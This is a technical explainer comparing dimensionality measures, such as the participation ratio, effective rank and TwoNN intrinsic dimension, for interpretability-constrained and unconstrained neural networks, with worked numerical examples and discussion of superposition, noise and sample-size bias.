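# Comparing the effective dimensionality of interpretability-constrained and unconstrained neural networks

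## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units (often called neurons), which turn the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, their activations. Training adjusts the weights, the strengths of the connections between units, until the network does its task well. Ordinary training doesn't require any single unit to represent something a person could name, and such units seem to be rare in large language models. One response from researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, is to add a rule or penalty to training that should make the network's internal workings easier to understand. A network trained this way is constrained, while one trained for the task alone is unconstrained.

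Interpretability-constrained networks often look simpler to the person inspecting them. A natural way to test whether they actually are simpler is to compare how many dimensions constrained and ordinary networks use to represent their inputs when doing the same job. A lower count for the constrained network would suggest that the constraint removed some complexity. But the count can also fall because the complexity has moved somewhere the count doesn't cover, and much of the difficulty is in telling these two cases apart.

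The difference matters for safety. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could train a readable network to mirror a larger model on a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal, and use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the network's computation people have inspected. If a network looks readable but does some of its computation in parts nobody has read, they may have missed the behaviour they were looking for.

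### From activations to eigenvalues

Take a layer with N units and run P inputs through the network. For each input, write the N activations as a row. The result is the activation matrix, with P rows and N columns. Each row is also a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the whole cloud of points is the layer's representation. A layer of three units and four inputs is enough to show the procedure:

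| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The column averages are 3, 3 and 1. Subtracting them leaves each unit's deviation from its own average. The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations (some papers divide by P − 1 instead of P). Units A and B each have variance 2, and their covariance is also 2. Unit C has variance 0.5 and zero covariance with A and B. The covariance matrix therefore has the rows (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5).

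The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and the cloud's variations along them are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard method for finding them. In the example, the eigenvalue is 4 for A and B rising together, 0.5 for C alone, and 0 for A rising while B falls, which never happens. So although the layer has three units, its four points lie on a plane, and 89 percent of the variance lies along one line in that plane.

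Effective dimensionality turns such a list of eigenvalues into one number, a soft count of the directions over which the variance is spread. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, describe the extremes for groups of recorded neurons. The count equals the number of neurons if they vary independently (and equally strongly), and it is one if they are all perfectly correlated, because the activity then falls on a line. For the example above, the count is about 1.25 by the participation ratio, a widely used formula covered in the next section.

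These counts assume that variance is a fair indicator of importance, and Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, give two reasons for caution. Features of the architecture can change the count independently of anything the network has learned, so only networks with similar architectures compare well. Normalisation can also arbitrarily rescale the variance of any direction. Both problems matter for constrained networks, since a constraint often changes the architecture, the scale of the activations, or both. A low count is also not good in itself. Across 568 layers of image-recognition networks, Elmoznino and Bonner found higher effective dimensionality in trained than in untrained networks, and the layers with higher counts tended to predict responses in monkey and human visual cortex better.

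### Three meanings of "dimension"

Suppose a layer of 100 units receives pictures of a clock hand at every possible angle, and each unit's activation is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of that angle. With suitable weights, the activation vectors trace a circle. The ambient dimension is 100, the number of units, regardless of their activations. The linear dimension is 2 because the circle lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions account for all of the variance. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the angle, fixes the position on the circle.

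*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) draws the same distinction for brain recordings and calls the linear one "embedding dimension". Effective dimensionality is also a linear measure. It is 2 for a circle with equal variance in both directions and approaches 1 as the circle flattens into a narrow ellipse.

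If some units also respond to the sine and cosine of twice the angle, the ring bends out of its plane and spans four linear dimensions, although one angle still describes every point on it. *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics* describes the extreme case, a ring that winds through every dimension of the space. Jazayeri and Ostojic recount a milder example in mice, where Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the joint activity of the cells that track head direction formed a twisted one-dimensional ring with a much larger linear dimension.

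*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear measures applied to curved data generally return the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. They can therefore greatly overstate the number of variables involved. Estimators of intrinsic dimension, which use distances between points, also have limitations. Calling one network "lower-dimensional" than another means little unless one knows which dimension the researchers measured.

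### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

None of these numbers counts features, which are what a person interpreting a network would most like to count. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a piece of text is inside quotation marks. A stricter definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, "any function of the input", would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property that humans understand", would leave out properties that a network may have discovered before people did. They loosely adopted the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

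In the working model, each feature is a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. If every feature lay along the axis of its own unit, all units would be monosemantic and a layer could hold no more features than it has units.

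Networks can exceed that limit through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. If features are rare, they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals.

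*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of the scheme with colours. Red, green and blue are represented as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every mixture of the three corresponds to a point in the plane, but some mixtures share a point. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). Allowing at most two of the colours at a time, the kind of sparsity that superposition depends on, removes the ambiguity but also rules out salmon and white, which need all three.

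There is reason to think that a network performs much worse when a constraint prevents its features from overlapping. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies a close relative of the 2022 toy model, with d dimensions, features that are each active with probability p, and an output function that raises its input to an odd power m. Without overlap, the best possible reduction in error is of order pd. With overlap, it is of order pd^m when features are very rare and there are more than d^m of them to store. For ten dimensions and m = 3, the second reduction is about a hundred times the first, constants aside. The model only copies its input, so this ratio can't be assumed to hold for language models, but the result does explain why training might work against such a constraint.

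If features overlap, reading units one at a time will not recover them. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model trained on the activations of a finished network. Its encoder converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a direction from a large learned dictionary and adds up the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few nonzero numbers. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct is the unexplained residual. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that activations compress better in an SAE's dictionary than under PCA or random controls, which supports sparsity as a statistical description without guaranteeing that a person can interpret the dictionary's entries.

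### Three families of constraint

Sparsity constraints force most weights or most activations to zero. Gao and colleagues, for instance, trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on Python code and, after each training step, zeroed all but the largest weights in every matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also constrained activations, but less strictly, leaving about one in four nonzero. A unit with few connections has less opportunity to mix concepts, and a reader has fewer paths to trace.

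Locality constraints give each unit a position, typically on a two-dimensional sheet, and penalise the network when neighbouring units respond very differently or when strong connections run over long distances. They are inspired by the cortex, where nearby neurons often respond to similar stimuli. Researchers hope that related units will form patches that a person can map, even if each unit still mixes several features.

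Other methods try to give each unit a single meaning. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al., 2022) does this by replacing the layer's activation function with one that lets strongly active units suppress the rest. Another method widens the layer until each feature can have its own unit.

### Reduction or relocation

One hypothesis is that a constraint reduces what the network represents. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) gives a geometric version of it. When r features share d dimensions and r is larger than d, the average squared overlap between features is at least (r − d)/(d(r − 1)). The three colours in a plane meet this bound exactly, at 1/4. If a sparse network can build its answers from fewer reusable parts, r falls, and once r is no larger than d, the minimum overlap is zero. This shows that features can be perpendicular but not that training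 will make them so, though the paper reports more nearly perpendicular features in its sparse networks. The premise also holds only for tasks that break down into reusable parts.

The rival hypothesis is that the same complexity reappears elsewhere. *Softmax Linear Units* raised this possibility about its own method. The new activation function made more units look interpretable, but it may have done so by "hiding" other features and making them harder to read than before. Both hypotheses can be partly right about the same network. A third possibility is that the constrained network represents less because it does less of the task. For example, the toy network that dropped three of its five features had a very clean representation. Researchers therefore prefer loss-matched comparisons, between networks with equal task loss (the error that training minimises), to comparisons between networks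 of equal size.

If complexity does move, it has at least six places to go, and a count on one layer's activations covers few of them.

- Other layers. A penalty on one site leaves its neighbours free. Gao and colleagues note that their activation limit applies where layers read from and write to the residual stream, the running sum that connects the layers of a transformer, and does not directly make the stream itself sparse.
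- Small activations. A feature whose activations are a tenth as large contributes a hundredth of the variance, so effective dimensionality hardly registers it. A later layer can amplify it again.
- Extra width. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes toy models by Jermyn and colleagues in which more units per layer made the units less polysemantic, at a higher computing cost. Each unit is easier to read, and there are more units to read.
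- Curved structure. A representation may need few coordinates and still bend through many linear dimensions. For several common neural codes, according to *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, linear dimension grows at least exponentially with intrinsic dimension. A low intrinsic count says nothing about how complicated the shape is.
- The weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that when two layers hold features in superposition, the connections between those features overlap too. Anyone who works out the feature-to-feature weights then finds real connections mixed with accidental ones. They call the note very preliminary. They think it likely that alignment work can ignore the accidental connections, but say that this claim needs serious scrutiny.
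- An unexplained residual. Here the complexity sits in whatever the interpretable description leaves out. An SAE may rebuild most of an activation vector from a handful of readable entries while the network goes on using the remainder.

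## Counting dimensions from variance: the participation ratio and rank measures

The three-unit layer in the previous section had eigenvalues of 4, 0.5 and 0. Dividing each eigenvalue (λ) by the sum of all three gives the share of the variance (p) along each direction: 0.89, 0.11 and 0. Variance-based measures of dimension differ mainly in how much weight they give to small shares.

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
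|---|---|---|
| Strict rank | Number of eigenvalues above zero | 2 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), the exponential of the entropy of the shares | 1.42 |
| Participation ratio (PR) | (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals 1/Σp² | 1.25 |
| Stable rank | Sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest | 1.13 |
| Thresholded rank | Number of eigenvalues above a chosen fraction of the largest, here 5 percent | 2 |
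| Components for 90 percent of variance | Smallest number of directions whose shares add up to at least 0.9 | 2 |

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the first five measures all give D, and the last gives nine-tenths of D, rounded up. The first five differ only when the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the PR as the strict rank with a penalty for unevenness. If r eigenvalues are nonzero, with mean μ and variance s², the PR is r/(1 + s²/μ²). In the example, r is 2 and s²/μ² is about 0.6, so the PR is again 1.25.

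Entropy also measures how evenly variance is spread across directions. It is zero when one direction has all the variance and ln D when D directions share it equally. The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy, therefore runs from 1 to the strict rank, as Gupta (2026) states in *The Geometry of Saturation*.

The names of these measures are not standardized, so two papers that report "effective rank" or "PR" may not have calculated the same thing. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" for the PR, while *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) uses it for a thresholded rank. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) applies the PR formula to the singular values of a matrix. For a centred activation matrix, the covariance eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values divided by the number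 of inputs, so substituting one for the other changes the result, sometimes by a lot.

### Which measures respond to small eigenvalues

The first four measures in the table belong to a family that ecologists use to count species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* defines the Hill number of order q as (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), where p is each species' share of the community. It is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. If p is a share of variance instead, order 0 is the strict rank, order 1 (taken as a limit) is the effective rank, order 2 is the PR, and the limit as q goes to infinity is the stable rank. Higher orders give more weight to large shares, so for any representation, strict rank ≥ effective rank ≥ PR ≥ stable rank. Some software lets the user choose the order. The driada package's documentation, *Effective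 Dimensionality Estimation*, lists it as a setting with a default of 2.

The measures differ in how much they count small eigenvalues in the tail. Adding an eleventh eigenvalue of 0.01 to ten eigenvalues of 1 raises the strict rank by 1, the effective rank by about 0.056, the PR by about 0.02 and the stable rank by 0.01. One low-variance direction barely changes the last three measures, but thousands can change them a lot, as the noise example below shows.

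The strict rank is rarely useful on real activations. *The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks* notes that fluctuations in neural activity often span every available dimension, in which case the strict rank equals the number of neurons. Rounding errors also turn zero eigenvalues into tiny nonzero ones. According to *A Critical Review of Methods for the Quantification of Phenotypic Variation*, a useful count has to exclude trivially small eigenvalues. The review found that one software package keeps eigenvalues "greater than zero" without documenting how it decides what counts as zero.

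An explicit threshold makes that choice visible, but the result can depend heavily on it. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* counted directions in activation data from three families of language models, using a threshold of 0.05 for its main results. The count fell steadily as the threshold rose, and at 0.20 it was 1 for Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 for Qwen. The remaining direction was the mean. Centring therefore matters too, because if the analyst doesn't subtract each unit's average, that average counts as a direction and can be larger than all the others.

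The 90 percent rule has a similar problem. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, calls such cut-offs simple and often arbitrary. In the example with ten equal eigenvalues, nine directions hold exactly 90 percent of the variance. Adding the eleventh eigenvalue of 0.01 lowers their share to just under 90 percent, so the count rises to ten. The rule also counts many small components when variance falls off slowly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors on 12 topics and converted the answers into vectors. Reaching 90 percent of the variance took 60 to 110 components, depending on the topic and on the model that produced the vectors, although the first two components held 25 to 41 percent.

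No single order of the family is right for all data. *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* favors the effective rank for personality data because a few broad factors hold much of the variance there and would dominate the PR. The same reasoning could apply to a network with a few very strong directions and many weak but meaningful ones. If the weak directions are mostly noise, the PR is the better choice. Reporting both measures takes little extra computation, and a gap between them shows that the estimated dimensionality depends on how much the weak directions count.

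### Rotation changes none of these measures

Suppose two networks each have two units and represent the same two independent features, with variances 4 and 1. In network 1, each feature has its own unit, so the covariance matrix has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Network 2 has the same cloud of points rotated by 45 degrees, so each unit mixes the two features equally and the covariance matrix has the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Both matrices have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, so both representations have a PR of 25/17, or about 1.47, even though a person would find network 1 much easier to read.

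This holds for any rotation. If R is the rotation matrix and C is the original covariance matrix, the rotated activations have covariance RᵀCR. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then Rᵀv is an eigenvector of RᵀCR with the same eigenvalue. The list of eigenvalues therefore stays the same, and so does every measure in the table.

This is a serious limitation for constrained networks, because many constraints are meant to line features up with units, and a constraint could succeed completely at that without changing the PR. An unchanged PR is therefore not evidence that the constraint failed, nor is a lower PR evidence that the units have become readable.

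Measures that use the coordinates do depend on the rotation. One such measure puts the variances of the individual units into the PR formula in place of the eigenvalues. Network 1 still gets 25/17, because its units are uncorrelated. Network 2 gets 5²/(2.5² + 2.5²) = 2. The unit-based value is never lower than the eigenvalue-based one, and the two are equal only if the units are uncorrelated. A gap between them shows that the directions of greatest variance don't coincide with the units. But those directions need not be the features, which may be correlated or overlap.

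One can also apply the formula to the coordinates of a single vector. *Differential Functionalism* explains that physicists use the reciprocal of such a ratio to distinguish a quantum state that extends over a whole system from one concentrated on a few sites. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to the vector that specifies which class of object an image generator should draw. They divided the square of the sum of the coordinates' absolute values by the sum of their squares. In five of the six class-conditional models they examined, the result was between about 18 and 26 for a vector of 1,152 coordinates, and in the sixth it was about 121.

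A simpler alternative is to count the units whose activation exceeds a threshold, but the count again depends heavily on the threshold. In REPA, one of the models Pham and colleagues studied, 704 coordinates remained when they removed those below 0.01, 390 at 0.02, and 42 at 0.05. The participation ratio of the same vector was about 18.

The PR describes how concentrated the vector is, but their pruning experiment shows that it doesn't give the number of coordinates the network needs. They set the smallest coordinates to zero at every step of image generation and measured the FID, a standard score for the distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Removing 448 coordinates barely changed the FID, from 7.17 to 7.21. Removing 762 raised it to 9.22, which they still regard as largely intact quality. Removing 1,110 raised it to 56, even though the 42 largest coordinates remained,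 more than twice as many as the PR.

The number of active units also depends on whether we count them for one input or across many. Each input may activate only ten units in a layer, but if different inputs activate different sets of ten, the representation as a whole can use hundreds of directions. A sparsity constraint on activations usually limits the number of active units per input, while the PR of the covariance matrix describes variation across inputs.

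### Rescaling one unit

Rescaling the whole layer by a constant leaves every measure in the table unchanged, because the shares of variance stay the same, so these measures don't measure the size of the spread. Schaeffer and colleagues found that metaphors about time were among the least varied of their 12 topics on measures of how tightly the answers cluster, but among the most varied on the effective rank and the PR. Most answers compared time to a river, and the small scatter around that common answer pointed in many directions. Similarly, a network that compresses its activations into a tiny region can keep a high PR.

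Rescaling a single unit does change the PR, and can raise or lower it depending on the factor. In the example from the start of this section, tripling the activations of unit C multiplies its variance by nine, from 0.5 to 4.5. The eigenvalues become 4.5, 4 and 0, and the PR rises from 1.25 to 1.99. Multiplying unit C's original activations by ten instead gives eigenvalues of 50, 4 and 0, and the PR falls to 1.16.

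Rescaling a unit's activation can change the participation ratio (PR) without changing the function the network computes. Many networks use units that output zero when their summed input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of such a unit by three triples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weights by three exactly cancels the effect on the rest of the network. A penalty on the size of activations can push a network toward a rescaled version that computes the same function, so part of any difference in PR may come from the scale of the activations.

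Invertible linear transformations of the activations can change the effective rank, contrary to Gupta's claim that they never do. For example, tripling unit C is an invertible linear transformation, and it raises the effective rank from 1.42 to 2.00. Rotations and uniform rescaling leave the effective rank unchanged.

One remedy is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation first, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. The PR of the example is then 1.8, whatever the scale of unit C. But this gives a unit that rarely responds as much influence as the most active unit in the layer. The PR also stops being invariant to rotation, so Networks 1 and 2 above, which had identical PRs, now have PRs of 2 and 1.47. Neither matrix is always better, but a comparison needs to use the same one for both networks, and a result that holds for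 only one matrix is fragile.

### Noise

Del Giudice stresses that effective dimensionality does not distinguish signal from noise, and that it rises as noise weakens the correlations between variables. How much it rises depends on the measure. For example, a layer of 1,000 units might have a signal that varies along ten directions, each with variance 1. Adding independent noise with variance 0.01 in every direction gives ten eigenvalues of 1.01 and 990 of 0.01.

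| Measure | Signal only | Signal and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 10 | 20 |
| PR | 10 | 39 |
| Effective rank | 10 | 194 |
| Components for 90 percent of variance | 9 | 800 |
| Strict rank | 10 | 1,000 |
| Eigenvalues above 5 percent of the largest | 10 | 10 |

The noise in any one direction is a hundred times weaker than the signal, but across all 1,000 directions it has as much total variance as the signal. The sum of the eigenvalues doubles from 10 to 20, so the numerator of the PR quadruples from 100 to 400. The denominator barely changes, from 10 to 10.3, because squaring makes the small eigenvalues negligible. The PR is therefore nearly four times too high. It is robust to a few small eigenvalues but not to a long tail of them, although it is sometimes described as robust to small eigenvalues without that qualification.

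The thresholded rank gives the right answer here only because the threshold falls in the gap between signal and noise. The same 5 percent threshold applied to singular values would count all 1,000 directions, since a variance ratio of about 1 to 100 corresponds to a singular-value ratio of about 1 to 10. Putting singular values into the PR formula would give about 595 instead of 39.

The PR also depends on the width of the layer. With the same ten signal directions and the same noise per direction, the PR is about 12 in a layer of 100 units and about 1,080 in a layer of 10,000. Some interpretability constraints work by making layers wider. If the noise per unit stays the same, the wider network will have a higher PR even when its signal is identical.

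In brain recordings, noise is whatever varies between repeated presentations of the same stimulus. An ordinary trained network produces the same activations every time it receives the same input, so it is less obvious what should count as noise. There are at least three candidates.

Dropout adds noise during training by setting randomly chosen units to zero. Developers normally switch it off after training, so this noise affects measurements only if someone leaves dropout on.

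Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which adds rounding errors. Rounding to steps of size Δ adds about Δ²/12 to each unit's variance if the steps are small compared with the unit's own variation. These errors spread over many directions, like the noise in the example, but they are the same every time the input is repeated.

Interference between overlapping features is also repeatable. It can look like noise to someone trying to read one feature, but the network's later layers receive it as part of their input. Subtracting it would mean measuring an idealised representation that the network doesn't have. (Superposition changes the PR in other ways too, which a later section covers.)

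A coordinate with low variance isn't necessarily noise. Pham and colleagues conjecture that the small coordinates of their vectors act as noise and that removing them can improve the images. But pruning improved FID from 7.17 to 7.16 at best, which is weak support for that explanation. Removing 1,110 coordinates sharply reduced image quality, which shows that some of the smaller ones contributed to it.

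### Too few inputs

Noise usually pushes the measures up, while a small sample of inputs pushes them down. With P inputs, the strict rank of a centred activation matrix can't exceed P − 1, however many directions the network uses. A small sample also lowers the PR, though the effect is harder to see.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, treat the activation matrix as a random sample from a much larger one. Experimenters choose P inputs from all the possible inputs and record Q units from a larger population. On average, the measured PR then follows approximately

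1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true).

P, Q and the true PR combine like electrical resistances in parallel, so the measured PR is smaller than any of them. A small sample therefore limits how large the measured PR can be.

The bias comes mostly from comparing inputs with themselves. The denominator of the PR is, up to a constant, the average squared inner product of activation vectors over all P² pairs of inputs. P of these pairs match an input with itself, and they inflate the denominator because an input overlaps much more strongly with itself than with a typical other input. Their share of the pairs grows as the sample shrinks. Pairing units with themselves has the same effect.

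The formula assumes that the true PR, P and Q are all large, that the data are centred, and that the activation vectors of different inputs have about the same length. It also assumes that all units respond about equally strongly overall. The derivation in the appendix omits centring for simplicity. The appendix also gives a more general version, in which 1/P becomes 1/(Pψ), where ψ is the effective fraction of inputs that produce a strong overall response. A similar factor multiplies Q.

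That factor could matter when one network has a constraint on its activations. Suppose two networks both have a true PR of 200, and we observe all their units on 1,000 inputs. If every input produces a response of similar strength in the first network, its measured PR is about 167. If ψ is one quarter in the second network, its 1,000 inputs count as only 250, and its measured PR is about 111. The second network's measured PR would be a third lower only because its responses vary more in strength from input to input.

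#### When every unit is observed

The 1/Q term applies when the recorded units stand in for a larger population, as they do in neuroscience. Researchers studying an artificial network usually have every unit in the layer. Chun and colleagues don't state outright that the term then drops out, but it follows from their derivation for matrices of finite size. Their corrected formula there gives separate weights to pairs of different units and pairs that repeat a unit. When the recorded units are the whole layer, all these weights become equal, and the result is an ordinary sum over units with no correction. What remains is

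1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/PR(layer).

The number of units still limits the layer's PR, but that limit is a property of the quantity researchers want to measure and no longer makes the measurement wrong.

The remaining term compresses differences between networks. If one layer has a true PR of 100 and another has a true PR of 400, measuring both on 200 inputs gives 1/(1/200 + 1/100) ≈ 67 and 1/(1/200 + 1/400) ≈ 133. A constraint that cut dimensionality to a quarter would therefore appear to cut it only in half, even though both networks were measured on the same inputs. With 2,000 inputs, the results would be about 95 and 333, a ratio of 3.5. For the same reason, similar PRs are weak evidence that two networks have similar dimensionality if both values are close to the number of inputs.

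#### Correcting the PR

Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by leaving out the pairs that cause it. They write the numerator and denominator of the centred PR as averages of products of four activations, using only combinations in which all the inputs differ and all the units differ. Each average is unbiased, but a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, so a small bias remains. In their analysis, it is usually negligible compared with the bias removed. A version for fully observed layers requires only the inputs to differ.

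Chun and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a true dimension of 50 and added noise. For 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula above (which leaves out the noise) predicts an ordinary PR of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of inputs and units, with a small error when either number was very small. The true dimension was unknown for four sets of brain recordings, so they compared how much different estimates changed as they used smaller parts of the data, and the corrected estimate changed least.

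Their language-model test used Llama 3 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. For each sentence, they took the 4,096-coordinate activation vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word). In the final layer, correcting for inputs alone did as well as correcting for both inputs and units, and correcting for units alone did as badly as no correction. This is expected when every unit is available.

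They also compared the layers using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The ordinary PR was much too low, but it still showed dimensionality rising toward the middle of the network and then falling. The corrected PR showed finer differences between layers that the ordinary PR missed. An uncorrected PR may therefore still rank the layers of one network roughly correctly. Using it to rank two differently trained networks is riskier, because their responses may be uneven to different degrees. In both cases, the size of the difference is unreliable.

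The same paper extends the correction to noise. The extension requires two runs, or trials, with the same inputs and units. Each product of four activations now uses two from the first run and two from the second. If the noise averages to zero and is independent between runs, its contribution cancels on average. Disturbances that persist across runs, such as slow drift in a recording, don't cancel.

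This extension doesn't help with most artificial networks, because two runs of a deterministic network are identical, so rounding errors and interference appear in both and stay in the result. The clearest case where it could help is dropout left on during measurement, which would differ between runs. Anyone who wants to exclude disturbances that repeat must first decide what the signal is, and no formula based on the eigenvalues can determine that.

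The effective rank also has a sample bias. Gupta found that it is of order 1/K for K samples and generally downward for the spectra in his experiments. The correction for the PR doesn't carry over directly, because the effective rank uses entropy, which contains a logarithm and isn't an average of products of activations. Researchers often just plot a measure against the number of inputs and check whether it levels off.

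Resampling is a poor substitute for that check. The bootstrap, a common way to obtain error bars, draws inputs from the sample with replacement, so each new sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct inputs. For this reason, the bootstrap counts in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* were at or below the full-sample value. Narrow bootstrap error bars show that the count is stable under resampling, but it can still be far too low.

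## Estimating intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours

Unlike the measures in the previous section, estimators of intrinsic dimension (ID) are designed to count the variables that underlie a curved representation, such as the single angle that determines position on the bent clock-hand ring. They use only the immediate surroundings of each point, where a smooth curve is nearly straight and a smooth surface is nearly flat.

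These estimators use how fast volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the length of a line segment, quadruples the area of a disc, and multiplies the volume of a ball in d dimensions by 2^d. If the activation vectors fill a small neighbourhood evenly, the number of neighbours grows at the same rate, so the distances to those neighbours depend on d.

### From a distance ratio to a dimension

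TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017), and it is now a common choice for studying neural networks.

Take one activation vector, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Assume that the density of points is constant out to r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the share of the ball's volume within that distance, which is (1/m)^d. Writing μ for the ratio r₂/r₁, this gives

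P(μ > m) = m^(−d), for m ≥ 1.

Crowding the points together shrinks both distances but doesn't change how their ratio is distributed. This independence from density is the method's main attraction, since real data are almost never equally dense everywhere.

Taking logarithms turns the law into P(ln μ > t) = e^(−dt), an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. For N points, treating the ratios as independent, the log-likelihood of a dimension d is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ. Its slope is zero where N/d equals Σ ln μ, so the estimate is

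d = N / Σ ln μ.

The estimated dimension is the reciprocal of the average log ratio. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, about 1.07 in ten dimensions and about 1.007 in a hundred. A high estimate therefore depends on very small differences between the two distances.

Facco and colleagues fit a straight line instead. For each ratio μ, they calculate the fraction F of points with a ratio no larger than μ, then plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ. The estimate is the slope of the line through the origin. They discard the tenth of the points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can tilt the line. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all points and 22.16 without the top tenth. On a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions), it was 2.01 either way, whereas a linear measure would give three.

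### Using more neighbours

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator, from 2004, uses k neighbours instead of two. If T_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

d = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(T_k/T_i) ]^(−1), summing over i from 1 to k − 1.

Analysts usually average the bracketed terms over all points, then take the reciprocal. With k = 2, this is the TwoNN formula. Larger values of k average out more of the random variation but require the density to be constant and the surface to be flat over a larger region.

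*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo et al., 2022) introduced Gride, which uses the ratio of a point's distances to any two of its neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th nearest. TwoNN is the special case that uses the first and second. Using more distant neighbours measures dimension at a larger scale without discarding any points.

The estimate depends on scale because noise and structure can have different sizes. A slightly rough sheet of paper looks three-dimensional at the scale of its bumps and flat from farther away. Facco and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 points on a plane and weak noise in 20 further directions. They reached larger scales by keeping fewer points, which increases the distance between neighbours. With about 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2. With more points, it rose as the neighbours came close enough for the noise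 to matter, and with very few it fell toward 1, since two points always lie on a line. They recommend looking for such a plateau and taking its height as the number of relevant directions.

Discarding points makes the estimate less precise. Denti and colleagues compared the two approaches on a harder example. They placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added strong noise to all three coordinates. The spiral's true dimension is 1.

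| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 1,000 points | 2.99 | 2.81 to 3.18 |
| TwoNN, 50 points | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN, 5 points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| Gride, 2nd and 4th neighbours | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| Gride, 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| Gride, 250th and 500th | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| Gride, 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

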